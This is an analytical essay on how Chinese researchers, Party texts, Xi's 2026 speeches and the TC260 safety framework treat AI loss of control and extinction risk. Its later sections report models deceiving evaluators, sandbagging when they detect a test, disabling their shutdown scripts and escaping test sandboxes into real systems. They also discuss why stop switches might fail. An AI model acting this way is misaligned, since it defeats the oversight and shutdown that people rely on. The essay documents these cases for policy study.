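### Zeng's argument about superintelligence

Zeng has explained his view more fully than the other three. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, 2026), a dialogue about why the world is paying attention to superintelligence, appeared in the People's Daily on 9 January. Peng, a commentator at the paper, began with the international call to suspend work on superintelligence and asked how superintelligence differed from artificial general intelligence (AGI).

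Zeng answered that AGI usually means an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has many uses. Superintelligence, Zeng said, would surpass people in every respect and would be close to a living being with its own consciousness. People would find its ideas hard to understand and its actions even harder to control. Peng objected that humanity had learned to manage every earlier technological revolution. Zeng replied that no earlier tool could think for itself and outthink its makers.

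Zeng called failed alignment and loss of control the core risks. Alignment means making a system's goals match human values. A small mismatch might be harmless in a weak system but could be catastrophic in a superintelligence, because the consequences grow with the system's abilities. A superintelligence would also learn from the bad human behaviour that fills the internet. As evidence that the problem had already begun, he cited research in which language models used deception to avoid replacement and hid misconduct when they recognised a test.

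At the Security Council in 2023, Zeng said that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, which does not by itself imply that it would harm them. In a March 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, he came closer to explaining why it might. He said superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants", and that many people expect it to compete with humans for resources and even endanger their survival. People who build a road over an anthill usually don't hate ants, but they want the land and care little about the ants. Zeng's argument therefore does not depend on the machine being evil, though he also raised that possibility in the People's Daily. The machine need not be conscious either, since an unconscious system could pursue the wrong goal just as effectively.

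Zeng's remedy is more debatable. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, will probably fail with superintelligence. He would rather have a system develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself than impose rules on it from outside. But a system with its own moral judgment might overrule the people in charge of it, and nobody knows how to check in advance that its judgment would be good. It is also unclear how this approach would fit with the human control that Zeng demands.

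He also wanted an international body with the power to act, and said it was better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to lead humanity into irreversible danger (万劫不复). He did not use the word "extinction" (灭绝), which the Global Times had printed under his name in 2023, so either he or the editors were more careful in the Party's main newspaper.

### Yao on deception

In June 2025, Yao predicted that large models will start to deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and he urged his audience to take "existential risks" seriously, according to the South China Morning Post report that MIRI cites. A month later, he signed the IDAIS Shanghai statement, which also concerns AI deception.

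The article he wrote with Bengio and colleagues explains how a lie could threaten humanity, which his two remarks do not. On its account, regulators and developers judge a model mostly by its behaviour in tests, and every other safeguard depends on these checks. A more capable model is better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests, for instance by producing false but convincing answers, and it might behave well only while somebody is watching. Developers would then release it, wrongly believing it was safe, and could discover its real goals too late to stop it.

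The article said that advanced systems "might" behave differently under evaluation. Yao made the much bolder prediction that they "will" deceive people. Experiments in which today's models mislead their testers support part of this prediction. They do not establish that every sufficiently intelligent model will deceive people, and they cannot show that the result would be extinction rather than frauds and accidents that people survive. Yao's claim is still easier to test than Zeng's, because researchers can study deception in existing models but have no superintelligence to examine.

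### Zeng and Xue in Washington

Zeng sat beside Xue at Bernie Sanders's event on Capitol Hill in April 2026. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Tsinghua I-AIIG dates the event to 30 April and MIRI to 29 April, possibly because of the time difference between Washington and Beijing.

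According to the Tsinghua institute, all four agreed that uncontrollable AI was plausible and not distant science fiction, and that current assessments might understate the danger. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence or "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out catastrophic risk to humans. He used the word "catastrophic" here, but had spoken of extinction in New York in 2023.

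Xue talked mainly about institutions. He called the existing regional and bilateral agreements "fragmented", and proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could collaborate on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and share risk monitoring. He also defended China's practice of starting with broad principles and adding narrower rules as the technology develops. In its memo, MIRI claims that Xue, Zeng and Yao have all expressed concern about "the deadly potential of superhuman AI", but it quotes Xue only on the agreements. He has put his name to an article about extinction and spoken at an event about existential risk, but his own statements are much less explicit than Zeng's, and none of these sources shows how likely he thinks extinction is.

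### Chinese experts who would not slow down

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, opposes slowing AI down. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, he said that development was the main thing, that China should not restrict AI just because of various fears, and that regulators should concentrate on making systems reliable and trustworthy. His exact phrasing is uncertain because the quotes come from the Russian news outlet SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, which took them from the news agency TASS, which had taken them from the South China Morning Post. The headline refers to "Chinese experts", but the article quotes only Gao.

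Gao would restrict only systems that can go beyond the limits their designers set or change their own goals, and let everything else proceed. Those are very close to the systems that Zeng fears, so the two men agree that such systems would be dangerous. Under Gao's approach, hospitals and factories could keep useful software that does not pose this danger. But the approach works only if regulators can recognise a dangerous system in time, and Yao's point about deception is a reason to doubt that they can.

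The best evidence about company executives is also indirect. *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), gives the author's impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That would explain why many executives ignore extinction without contradicting themselves. By Zeng's definitions, AGI is a tool and the gravest dangers come with superintelligence, so someone who expects only AGI has no strong reason to worry about human survival.

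But the same author reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". Researchers think self-improvement is one of the main ways AGI could become superintelligence. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red line on self-improvement, but a model that trained itself with its makers' approval and help would not necessarily cross it. Neither company denied extinction risk in these remarks, and other executives may worry more than they say.

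In 2023 some practitioners criticised the pause letter for sowing fear, the South China Morning Post reported. The fullest record of such objections comes from a survey that Zeng helped run.

### How far the signatories speak for their colleagues

In the days after the pause letter appeared, 566 people across China answered an anonymous online questionnaire. The main question was whether they supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng and three colleagues reported the results in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance.

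| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support the pause | 27.39% |
| Support a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.57% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

The answers in the table add up to about 93%, with no explanation for the rest. Among people who worked on large models, 45.71% opposed the pause and just over 27% supported one of the two versions, so even those with the most to lose from a pause were divided. Regulation had much broader support. Some 91% of all respondents, and 81% of those who worked on large models, thought that every large model used in public-facing services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework. Most (86%) also expected large models to have a positive effect on society.

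Only some of the reasons for opposing a pause concerned the size of the danger. Some respondents rejected the extinction warnings because they thought that large models were overrated and that even future AI would not have abilities beyond human imagination, which made the concerns "meaningless". Others thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, or that China should develop AI and govern it at the same time. Still others argued that nobody could enforce a pause, which even someone terrified of AI could believe, and one comment dismissed the call as "just a show". Supporters of a pause mentioned threats to human existence, enslavement and even the destruction of the world, but there is no count of how many did so.

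Zeng deserves some credit for publishing a result that did not favour the letter he had signed, but the survey is a weak measure of Chinese scientific opinion. The respondents came from many fields, including the humanities and health care, and Zeng and his co-authors do not explain how they recruited them. They also attribute one opinion to 0.15% of participants, which is less than one person. Above all, they asked about a six-month pause, not the probability of extinction, and they asked in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was a few weeks old. The survey shows that neither support for a pause nor opposition to it was a fringe position among those who answered, but not how many Chinese AI researchers now agree with Yao and Zeng.

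The signature lists don't show how many Chinese researchers share this concern. American and European organisations ran the campaigns, and a Chinese researcher who didn't sign may not have seen the letter, may not have wanted to sign a foreign petition, or may have disagreed with it. The Chinese names that recur belong to senior people with international careers, but others have also raised the concern. MIRI notes that Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". Yang (2025), of Fudan University, took the catastrophic danger seriously in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, but observed that scholars disagree about what kind of problem superintelligence poses.

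China's scientific societies have taken a more cautious collective position. In April 2026, sixteen of them, including those for computer science, automation and AI, issued a joint initiative on AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*, the societies made human well-being the guiding principle and security the baseline requirement, opposed "technological hegemony", and wanted to help the public accurately understand AI's current stage of development and potential risks. The summary does not mention extinction or loss of control. The societies all belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, their official national body, so their text reflects both what their members believe and what the institutions could agree to publish.

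## National plans, diplomatic texts and leaders' speeches from 2017 to 2026

The Communist Party and the Chinese government have worded their plans about as cautiously as the scientific societies worded their joint initiative. From the first national AI plan in 2017 to the Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025, they asked for safe and controllable AI, and the main texts do not mention human extinction. Chinese officials accepted stronger wording abroad, including a reference to catastrophic harm in November 2023. Xi Jinping used the term 失控 (loss of control) at a Politburo meeting in January 2026, and in July he applied it to AI in a public speech.

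### National plans and Party decisions

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan said AI was likely to change employment, unsettle law and social ethics, threaten privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It told officials to keep AI development "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), and to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

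Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, three months after Zhang Jun's speech to the Security Council. Its strongest sentence requires developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to ensure it always remains under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). This is more precise than the 2017 term "controllable", which could also refer to procurement.

The initiative also states that AI governance bears on the future of humanity. Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning agency, repeated this at a press conference in June 2026, as Xinhua reported in *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026). Neither Zhou nor the drafters explained what might happen to humanity. Out of context, the phrase sounds like a warning about survival, but it would suit a speech about inequality between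 rich and poor countries just as well.

In July 2024, the Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform at its Third Plenum. The decision is the most authoritative of the texts, and it addresses the dangers of AI in one clause, which orders the establishment of a system for supervising AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The clause is in the part on national security, in a paragraph that also covers food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Central Committee therefore regarded AI as a public hazard that needs permanent oversight, as well as an industry to promote, but it did not describe the hazard. The decision contains more than 300 reforms, most of them described just as briefly, so the clause's brevity is weak evidence of what the leaders fear.

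The Politburo devoted a study session to AI in April 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the state media's summary as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, which notes that the session was the first on AI since 2018. Xi talked mostly about achieving superiority in AI through better Chinese chips and software, but he also called for new laws and regulations and a way of monitoring technological risks.

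Three months later, at the World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework and the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Action Plan. According to MIRI, the ministry renewed its call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". The plan includes safety and controllability as one of its principles, but does not describe what an uncontrolled system might do. The IDAIS scientists, who had met in the same city days before, were much more specific in their statement on deception.

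In August 2025, the State Council issued its opinions on AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through the whole economy. It wanted the adoption rate of AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The opinions are more specific about technical faults than the earlier texts. They mention models whose workings nobody can inspect (黑箱, "black box"), hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination, all of which people who use AI already encounter. They do not discuss the possibility of a model deceiving its testers, which would be a much more serious black-box problem.

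In October 2025, the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations call for stronger AI governance through better laws, policies, norms for applications and ethical guidelines. They also list AI among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national security capabilities. The national legislature adopted the much longer full plan in March 2026. The table covers the recommendations, not the full plan.

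| Text | Strongest wording on risk | Extinction | Catastrophe from AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | Keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" | No | No | No, only "controllable" |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Ensure that AI always remains under human control | No | No | Not by name, but it requires human control |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Establish a system for supervising AI safety | No | No | No |
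| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Build "a widely recognized safety governance framework" | No | No | No, only "safe and controllable" |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | Guard against risks from black-box models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination | No | No | No |
| Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Strengthen AI governance and improve laws, policies, norms and ethical guidelines | No | No | No |

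The 2023 initiative contains the strongest sentence about control, and the domestic texts of 2025 are milder, so the wording does not become steadily more alarming. One reason may be that the initiative was written for foreign governments, which had just begun to discuss frontier AI, while the AI Plus opinions were written to guide Chinese ministries and provinces in spreading the technology. Officials with adoption targets need to know about hallucinations more urgently than about superintelligence.

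National plans in the United States and Britain do not mention extinction either. The White House wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the most powerful systems might create new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It admitted that the inner workings of frontier AI are poorly understood and recommended research on controlling it. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mainly about growth. The British government did say in its National AI Strategy of 2021 that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", and none of the Chinese texts in the table contains anything similar. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech in October 2023, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over it. Compared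 with the American and British plans, it is quite normal for a national plan to omit extinction, but the Chinese plans are more unusual in saying so little about how a powerful system might go wrong.

### What China accepted and said abroad

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China sent a delegation and, with 27 other countries and the European Union, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration says that the most significant capabilities of frontier models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It also says that substantial risks may come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

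The second phrase, on alignment, matters more than the word "catastrophic". An alignment problem can arise even when everyone involved means well, whereas misuse requires a criminal or a hostile state. China's government therefore accepted AI safety researchers' central technical worry in 2023, in a text that other governments can quote back to it. MIRI's memo, compiled to show China's willingness to cooperate, quotes two blander sentences from the declaration but not this one.

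The declaration is still weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Britain, as host, had a large influence on the wording, and a government may accept a phrase it would never have written itself in order to take part. The declaration is also not binding, and the harm it describes is catastrophic, not existential. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministerial statement.

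On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only known case in which Xi and an American president have jointly ruled out a particular use of AI. The agreement addresses one route to mass death, in which a system that controlled missiles could, for example, mistake a false radar signal for an attack and launch them before anyone had checked. Such a system would not need its own goals or much intelligence, so one can support the agreement while dismissing everything Zeng has said about superintelligence. The agreement covers only nuclear weapons, whereas Zeng wanted human control over all AI-enabled weapons, and it is a shared position, not a treaty that inspectors could verify.

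At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", according to MIRI's transcript. The term means a large, obvious danger that people ignore until it does harm, and Party leaders often use it for financial risks. Ding also said that rules made under the United Nations should turn AI into Ali Baba's treasure cave and keep it from becoming Pandora's box. He compared safety measures to a car's brakes, which let the driver accelerate with confidence.

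MIRI is right to count the speech as a sign that China wants to coordinate on AI, but the speech is weaker evidence of concern about extinction. Ding attributed the danger to competition between states and did not mention a machine that people could not stop. He also did not say what was in Pandora's box. His argument overlaps with the IDAIS scientists' case for cooperation in Venice. But the brakes in his comparison are there to let the car go faster, whereas Chinese scientists have signed some open letters asking developers to slow down or stop.

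### A phrase missing from the January 2026 summary

Xi's first known reference to technology going out of control came at a Politburo study session on 30 January 2026. The subject was "future industries", which Xi said included quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines). Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave the introductory lecture. Two of his colleagues had signed the IDAIS statement on AI deception in Shanghai six months earlier, but nothing published about the session links that statement to what Yu or Xi said.

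The state news agency, Xinhua, published its summary the next day. In CSIS's bilingual version, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi tells officials only to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). Xinhua's English report, *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), uses the phrase "prevent related risks", which is no more specific.

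Four months later, the leadership published the whole speech in Qiushi, the Party's leading theory journal. Xinhua's *Xi's article on developing future industries to be published* (2026) announced that it would appear on 1 June. The full text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), gives the wording that "related risks" had replaced. Xi wanted systems for monitoring technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. He told officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, and gave as examples technology going out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethical norms (伦理失范) and misuse of data (数据滥用).

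The summary of Xi's January speech kept his instruction about risk but dropped the examples, so anyone who searched the official record between February and May would have concluded that he had not mentioned loss of control. Its writers may only have wanted to save space, since they shortened every part of the speech. The same thing could have happened with the April 2025 session on AI, which outsiders also know only from a summary.

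Xi's remark in January is not clear evidence of fear of AI either. He was talking about all the future industries together, and people can lose control of an engineered microbe as well as a robot. The remark was also brief, one item in a list near the end of his fifth and last point. The first four were about planning, research, the role of companies and financial support. He did tell officials that they had to understand new technology to govern it, and that they could not go on like the blind men in the fable who each touch one part of an elephant.

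On 8 July 2026, Xi told the country's leading scientists and engineers that frontier technologies such as AI were developing faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "becoming increasingly apparent" (日益显现), as translated by the newsletter Tracking People's Daily in *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), read this as a change of tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

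Trivium, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, has a point, because an effect that is becoming apparent must already have begun. But Xi's examples of what to manage were conflicts between rules, ethical problems and the protection of important facilities. He did not mention loss of control. These remarks also came in the last of his six numbered points. His first point listed AI ahead of the other frontier fields in which China should organise major research projects.

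### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Nine days later, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was the first time he had attended in person. António Guterres and foreign heads of state and government were in the audience. Xi also celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body based in Shanghai. The official English text of the speech is *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), and a provincial foreign affairs office published the speech in Chinese and English side by side.

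Early in the speech, Xi asked four questions that he thought humanity had to answer. The first was how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think (当机器开始思考,人类如何与之相处). The others were about security when algorithms take part in decisions, governance that keeps up with ethical problems, and sharing the benefits as the gap between countries widens. He then made four "observations", on innovation, risk, the diversity of civilisations and global governance.

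He began his observation on risk by saying that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He wanted governments to take seriously "the various types of inherent and secondary risks" of AI (各类内生和衍生风险). He also wanted them to build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent malicious use, and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the same paragraph he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others.

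Little of this was new. The sentence about human control repeats the 2023 initiative word for word in Chinese. Monitoring, warning and emergency response were already in the AI Plus opinions and in his January speech. He later said that China was improving its laws, policies, norms and ethical guidelines, a list taken from the recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan. He wanted AI to be 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable), the same three words that the State Council used in 2017.

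The new element comes near the end, where Xi called in the English text for precise and effective oversight, and for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence is somewhat more urgent. A literal translation would be that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must hold to the right direction, the more precisely they must judge the extent of regulation, and the more promptly they must improve measures to guard against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). In this version, the need for precautions grows with the speed of AI, which is close to what the IDAIS scientists had argued in London three months earlier.

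Elsewhere the English version makes Xi sound more concerned about safety than the Chinese does. The English says China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese says it has always given equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重), a standard formula in Party documents. Xi illustrated this with a horse, an image Zhang Jun had also used in 2023. Zhang's horse had slipped its reins, while Xi's was a 千里马, a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and he wanted it to run both fast and steadily.

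The foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), leaves out the sentence about loss of control but includes the inherent and secondary risks and the demand that AI stay under human control. The omission probably means little, because the ministry cut the whole paragraph, including the proverb, and the full speech was available the same day. But a researcher who relied on the summary would miss the most important term in the speech, as readers of the January summary did.

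Xi's term 失控 is open to interpretation. MIRI presents the speech as a warning that "AI could escape human control". Xi may have meant that, but the term would also cover delivery robots that stopped obeying commands. He did not say who might lose control, of what kind of system, or what would follow. He also did not mention extinction, catastrophe, or any system that pursues its own goals, deceives its makers or copies itself.

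Arcesati, writing in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the DigiChina forum on the speech, thinks the term is best understood as the risk of AI systems behaving in ways they should not. Neither the speech nor other policy signals convince her that China's leaders are worried about alignment, but she sees the reference to "inherent" risk as one hint that Xi might be. An inherent risk arises from the technology itself, so the phrase could refer to flaws in how a model works, and perhaps to a fear that models will behave unpredictably.

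Xi's wording is only weak evidence that he meant alignment. TC260's 2025 framework also separates risks inherent in the technology from those that come from its use, so Xi's speechwriters may have taken a distinction that regulators already used. Inherent flaws also include ordinary ones, such as hallucinations, which the AI Plus opinions mention. And China had endorsed the phrase "alignment with human intent" at Bletchley Park almost three years earlier, so Xi had more exact language available if he meant alignment. Arcesati would judge by whether such signals lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

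Xiaomeng Lu attributes the change of tone to the progress of Chinese models. She writes in the same forum that while China lagged, decision-makers considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Existential risk seemed less imminent to them than to some Western researchers. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she argues, leaders have a greater incentive to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns. Lu does not claim to know how sincere the shift is, and she notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

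Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, expects the speech to have practical effects soon, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Yet Xi listed innovation before risk, and under innovation he urged countries to encourage open source. Schaefer takes this to mean that China is not ready to give up open models despite the safety concerns, partly because their popularity makes other countries depend on Chinese technology. Encouraging open source is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control, because nobody can recall an open model. The emergency response systems he asked for could not rely on shutting such a model down.

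## The AI Safety Governance Framework and the rules on AI agents

Xi did not explain in Shanghai what losing control of AI would involve, but TC260, a Chinese standards committee, had described it almost two years earlier, in September 2024. The first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI might copy itself and try to take control from people. The third edition, of 14 September 2026, describes models that had refused to shut down and refers to risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). None of the three editions is binding. A policy on AI agents that three government bodies issued in May 2026 has more authority, but it covers a milder loss of control, from which a company can recover.

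### Who writes the framework

TC260 is part of China's national standards system. The Standardization Administration formed it, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). TC260 writes the framework under the guidance of the CAC, whose staff do some of the drafting. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the third edition, names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre as participants. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, puts the total at 26 research institutes, universities and companies. TC260 published the second edition with the national computer emergency response centre, which also belongs to the CAC. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in that edition's acknowledgements.

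The regulator is therefore more involved in the text than the word "guidance" suggests. But the framework is not a statement by the whole government, and the cover bears only TC260's name. State media have sometimes presented it as a government statement. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, wrote that "the Chinese government" had drafted the second edition, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) said that the government had issued the third.

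Sheehan and Singer considered whether the framework was mainly diplomacy and concluded that its audience was mostly domestic. TC260 does publish it in English as well as Chinese, and wrote the first edition to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But TC260 released the second edition during a Chinese cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the UN General Assembly the following week, where China presented a different initiative. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the framework is better evidence of what Chinese regulators worry about than a text written to impress foreigners would be.

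The day after the third edition's release, reporters asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill humanity. He called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and cited the new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). In the remarks the article quotes, he did not mention extinction or repeat TC260's phrase about human survival.

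### How a voluntary text can turn into a duty

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained on state television why companies might follow a framework that nobody can enforce. In China Daily's English excerpts, he says that regulators "may follow this guideline" when they oversee AI products. He is firmer in the Chinese transcript, in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). There he calls the framework a ruler (尺子) that regulators can use to measure companies, and says that companies therefore have to meet it themselves first. Wen is a scholar, not a regulator, but his advice is sensible for a company that depends on the regulator's goodwill.

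The framework can also lead to formal standards. In the first edition, TC260 only raised the idea of grading AI systems. In the second, it set out five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading risks ten days after the second edition came out.

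The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A recipe chatbot in one supermarket would presumably score low on all three, and an agent that balanced a national power grid would score high. Only the intelligence criterion concerns what the model itself can do. Regulators could use it to address worries about uncontrollable AI within ordinary regulation, since it allows them to treat a very capable model as risky before anyone has put it to a dangerous use. TC260 kept all three criteria in the third edition.

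But listing a risk in the framework does not guarantee that a standard will follow. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the second edition, and point out that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. OhmyNews lists cognitive warfare (the use of false news and propaganda to shape what people think), threats to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions among the concerns of the third edition. It finds most notable the entry that treats other countries' export controls as an "inherent" safety risk of AI, though TC260 had already included that entry in 2024. Standards writers have to divide their time between all these subjects and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

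### Loss of control in the three editions

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might happen | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | AI's intelligence makes a sudden leap, and it then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power | AI develops faster than people can foresee or control, and may escape human control |
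| When | "In the future" | After an unexpected leap | Signs of self-improvement are already visible |
| Principle on preventing loss of control | None | Added | Kept, with agents as the leading example |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers the risk of AI escaping human control in one sentence, the last entry in its list of risks. TC260 treated it as an ethical risk rather than a technical problem, and listed it after discrimination and changing views of employment and fertility. The English edition says that "there is a risk" of AI attempting "to seize control from humans". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, uses the more guarded wording that such a future "could not be ruled out", which probably follows the Chinese text. The first countermeasure TC260 gave for ethical risks was to filter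 training data and check outputs, which would do little to stop a system that was already copying itself.

The second edition's "leap" makes the scenario harder to prepare for. TC260 has always recommended agile governance, in which regulators follow the technology closely and adjust their measures as it changes. This works if AI becomes dangerous gradually, because regulators can see the danger coming and tighten the rules in time. If AI's abilities jump, regulators may get no warning, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

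TC260 did propose some safeguards of this kind in 2025. Sheehan and Singer point to circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it exceeds a set limit, such as a number of transactions per minute, and one-click control lets a person stop it. Zhang Jun had called for a stop button two years earlier, at the Security Council. A new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages. But all these measures depend on the system being unable to disable the switch, and the behaviour TC260 described a year later calls that into question.

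TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with AI's progress from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend (自加速态势), in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. It says people should therefore be alert to whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what they can foresee and control. The preface does not forecast that this will happen, but it includes a mechanism for rapid change, which the 2024 passage did not, and describes it in the present tense.

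The committee made two more changes relevant to extinction. It called for active research into consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). It also promised timely measures against risks that harm the public's rights, the public interest, national security or human survival and development. The corresponding sentence in 2024 covered national security, the public interest and individual rights, but not humanity as a whole.

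Neither change commits anyone to much, because research into norms may not produce any and a catastrophe need not end humanity. The word 生存 can also mean subsistence, but TC260 applied it to humankind (人类) in a list of things that AI might endanger, so "survival" is the natural reading. A threat to human survival is an existential risk by the definitions used here, though TC260 did not explain in that sentence how AI would cause it.

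### What the commentary on the CAC's website adds

An expert had already used the same phrase in a commentary on the CAC's website explaining the second edition. According to The Straits Times, the expert wrote that the principle on loss of control was meant to guard against risks that threaten human survival and development, and mentioned a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". The newspaper does not name the expert, but its description fits the commentary by Wang Yingchun, who linked the second edition to humanity's long-term survival.

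Such a commentary has some official approval, because the CAC chose to publish it. The regulator evidently did not mind if companies and local officials read that the survival of humanity was at stake. But the opinions are the author's, the CAC can issue rules that ignore them, and companies have no legal duty to follow them. Sheehan and Singer similarly consider the second edition's explainers as a whole an imperfect guide to future regulation, but a useful record of how influential scholars understand the document.

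The commentary alone therefore could not show that Chinese regulators worried about human survival. The third edition is better evidence, since the phrase is in TC260's own text and the CAC guided the drafting. A remark by Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, is even better evidence of what worries the regulator. On 1 September 2026, she called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass isolated test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, from the same Reuters report, includes the remark. But she was speaking about incidents and, in that account, does not mention human survival.

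### Models that deceive testers and refuse to shut down

Two weeks later, TC260 described the same kind of incident in more detail. Among the risks inherent in models, it wrote that a model may break rules to complete a task, give itself unauthorised access to systems and outside resources, and bypass security. A model may even actively deceive the people who evaluate it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Some of this behaviour is close to the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists drew in Beijing in 2024.

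A box in the text gives three examples:

- Some models went on working after a user told them to stop, by altering or disabling the script that was supposed to shut them down.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models that wanted a better test score used flaws in an isolated environment to get out of it and broke into real systems outside.

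TC260 attributes the examples to reports from the industry, and the box does not name a model or company. The third example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

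TC260 warned that such behaviour could defeat safety limits and let a model evade human intervention. It saw new challenges for people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and for the validity of safety tests. Yao raised the same concern about deception, but TC260 does not predict extinction.

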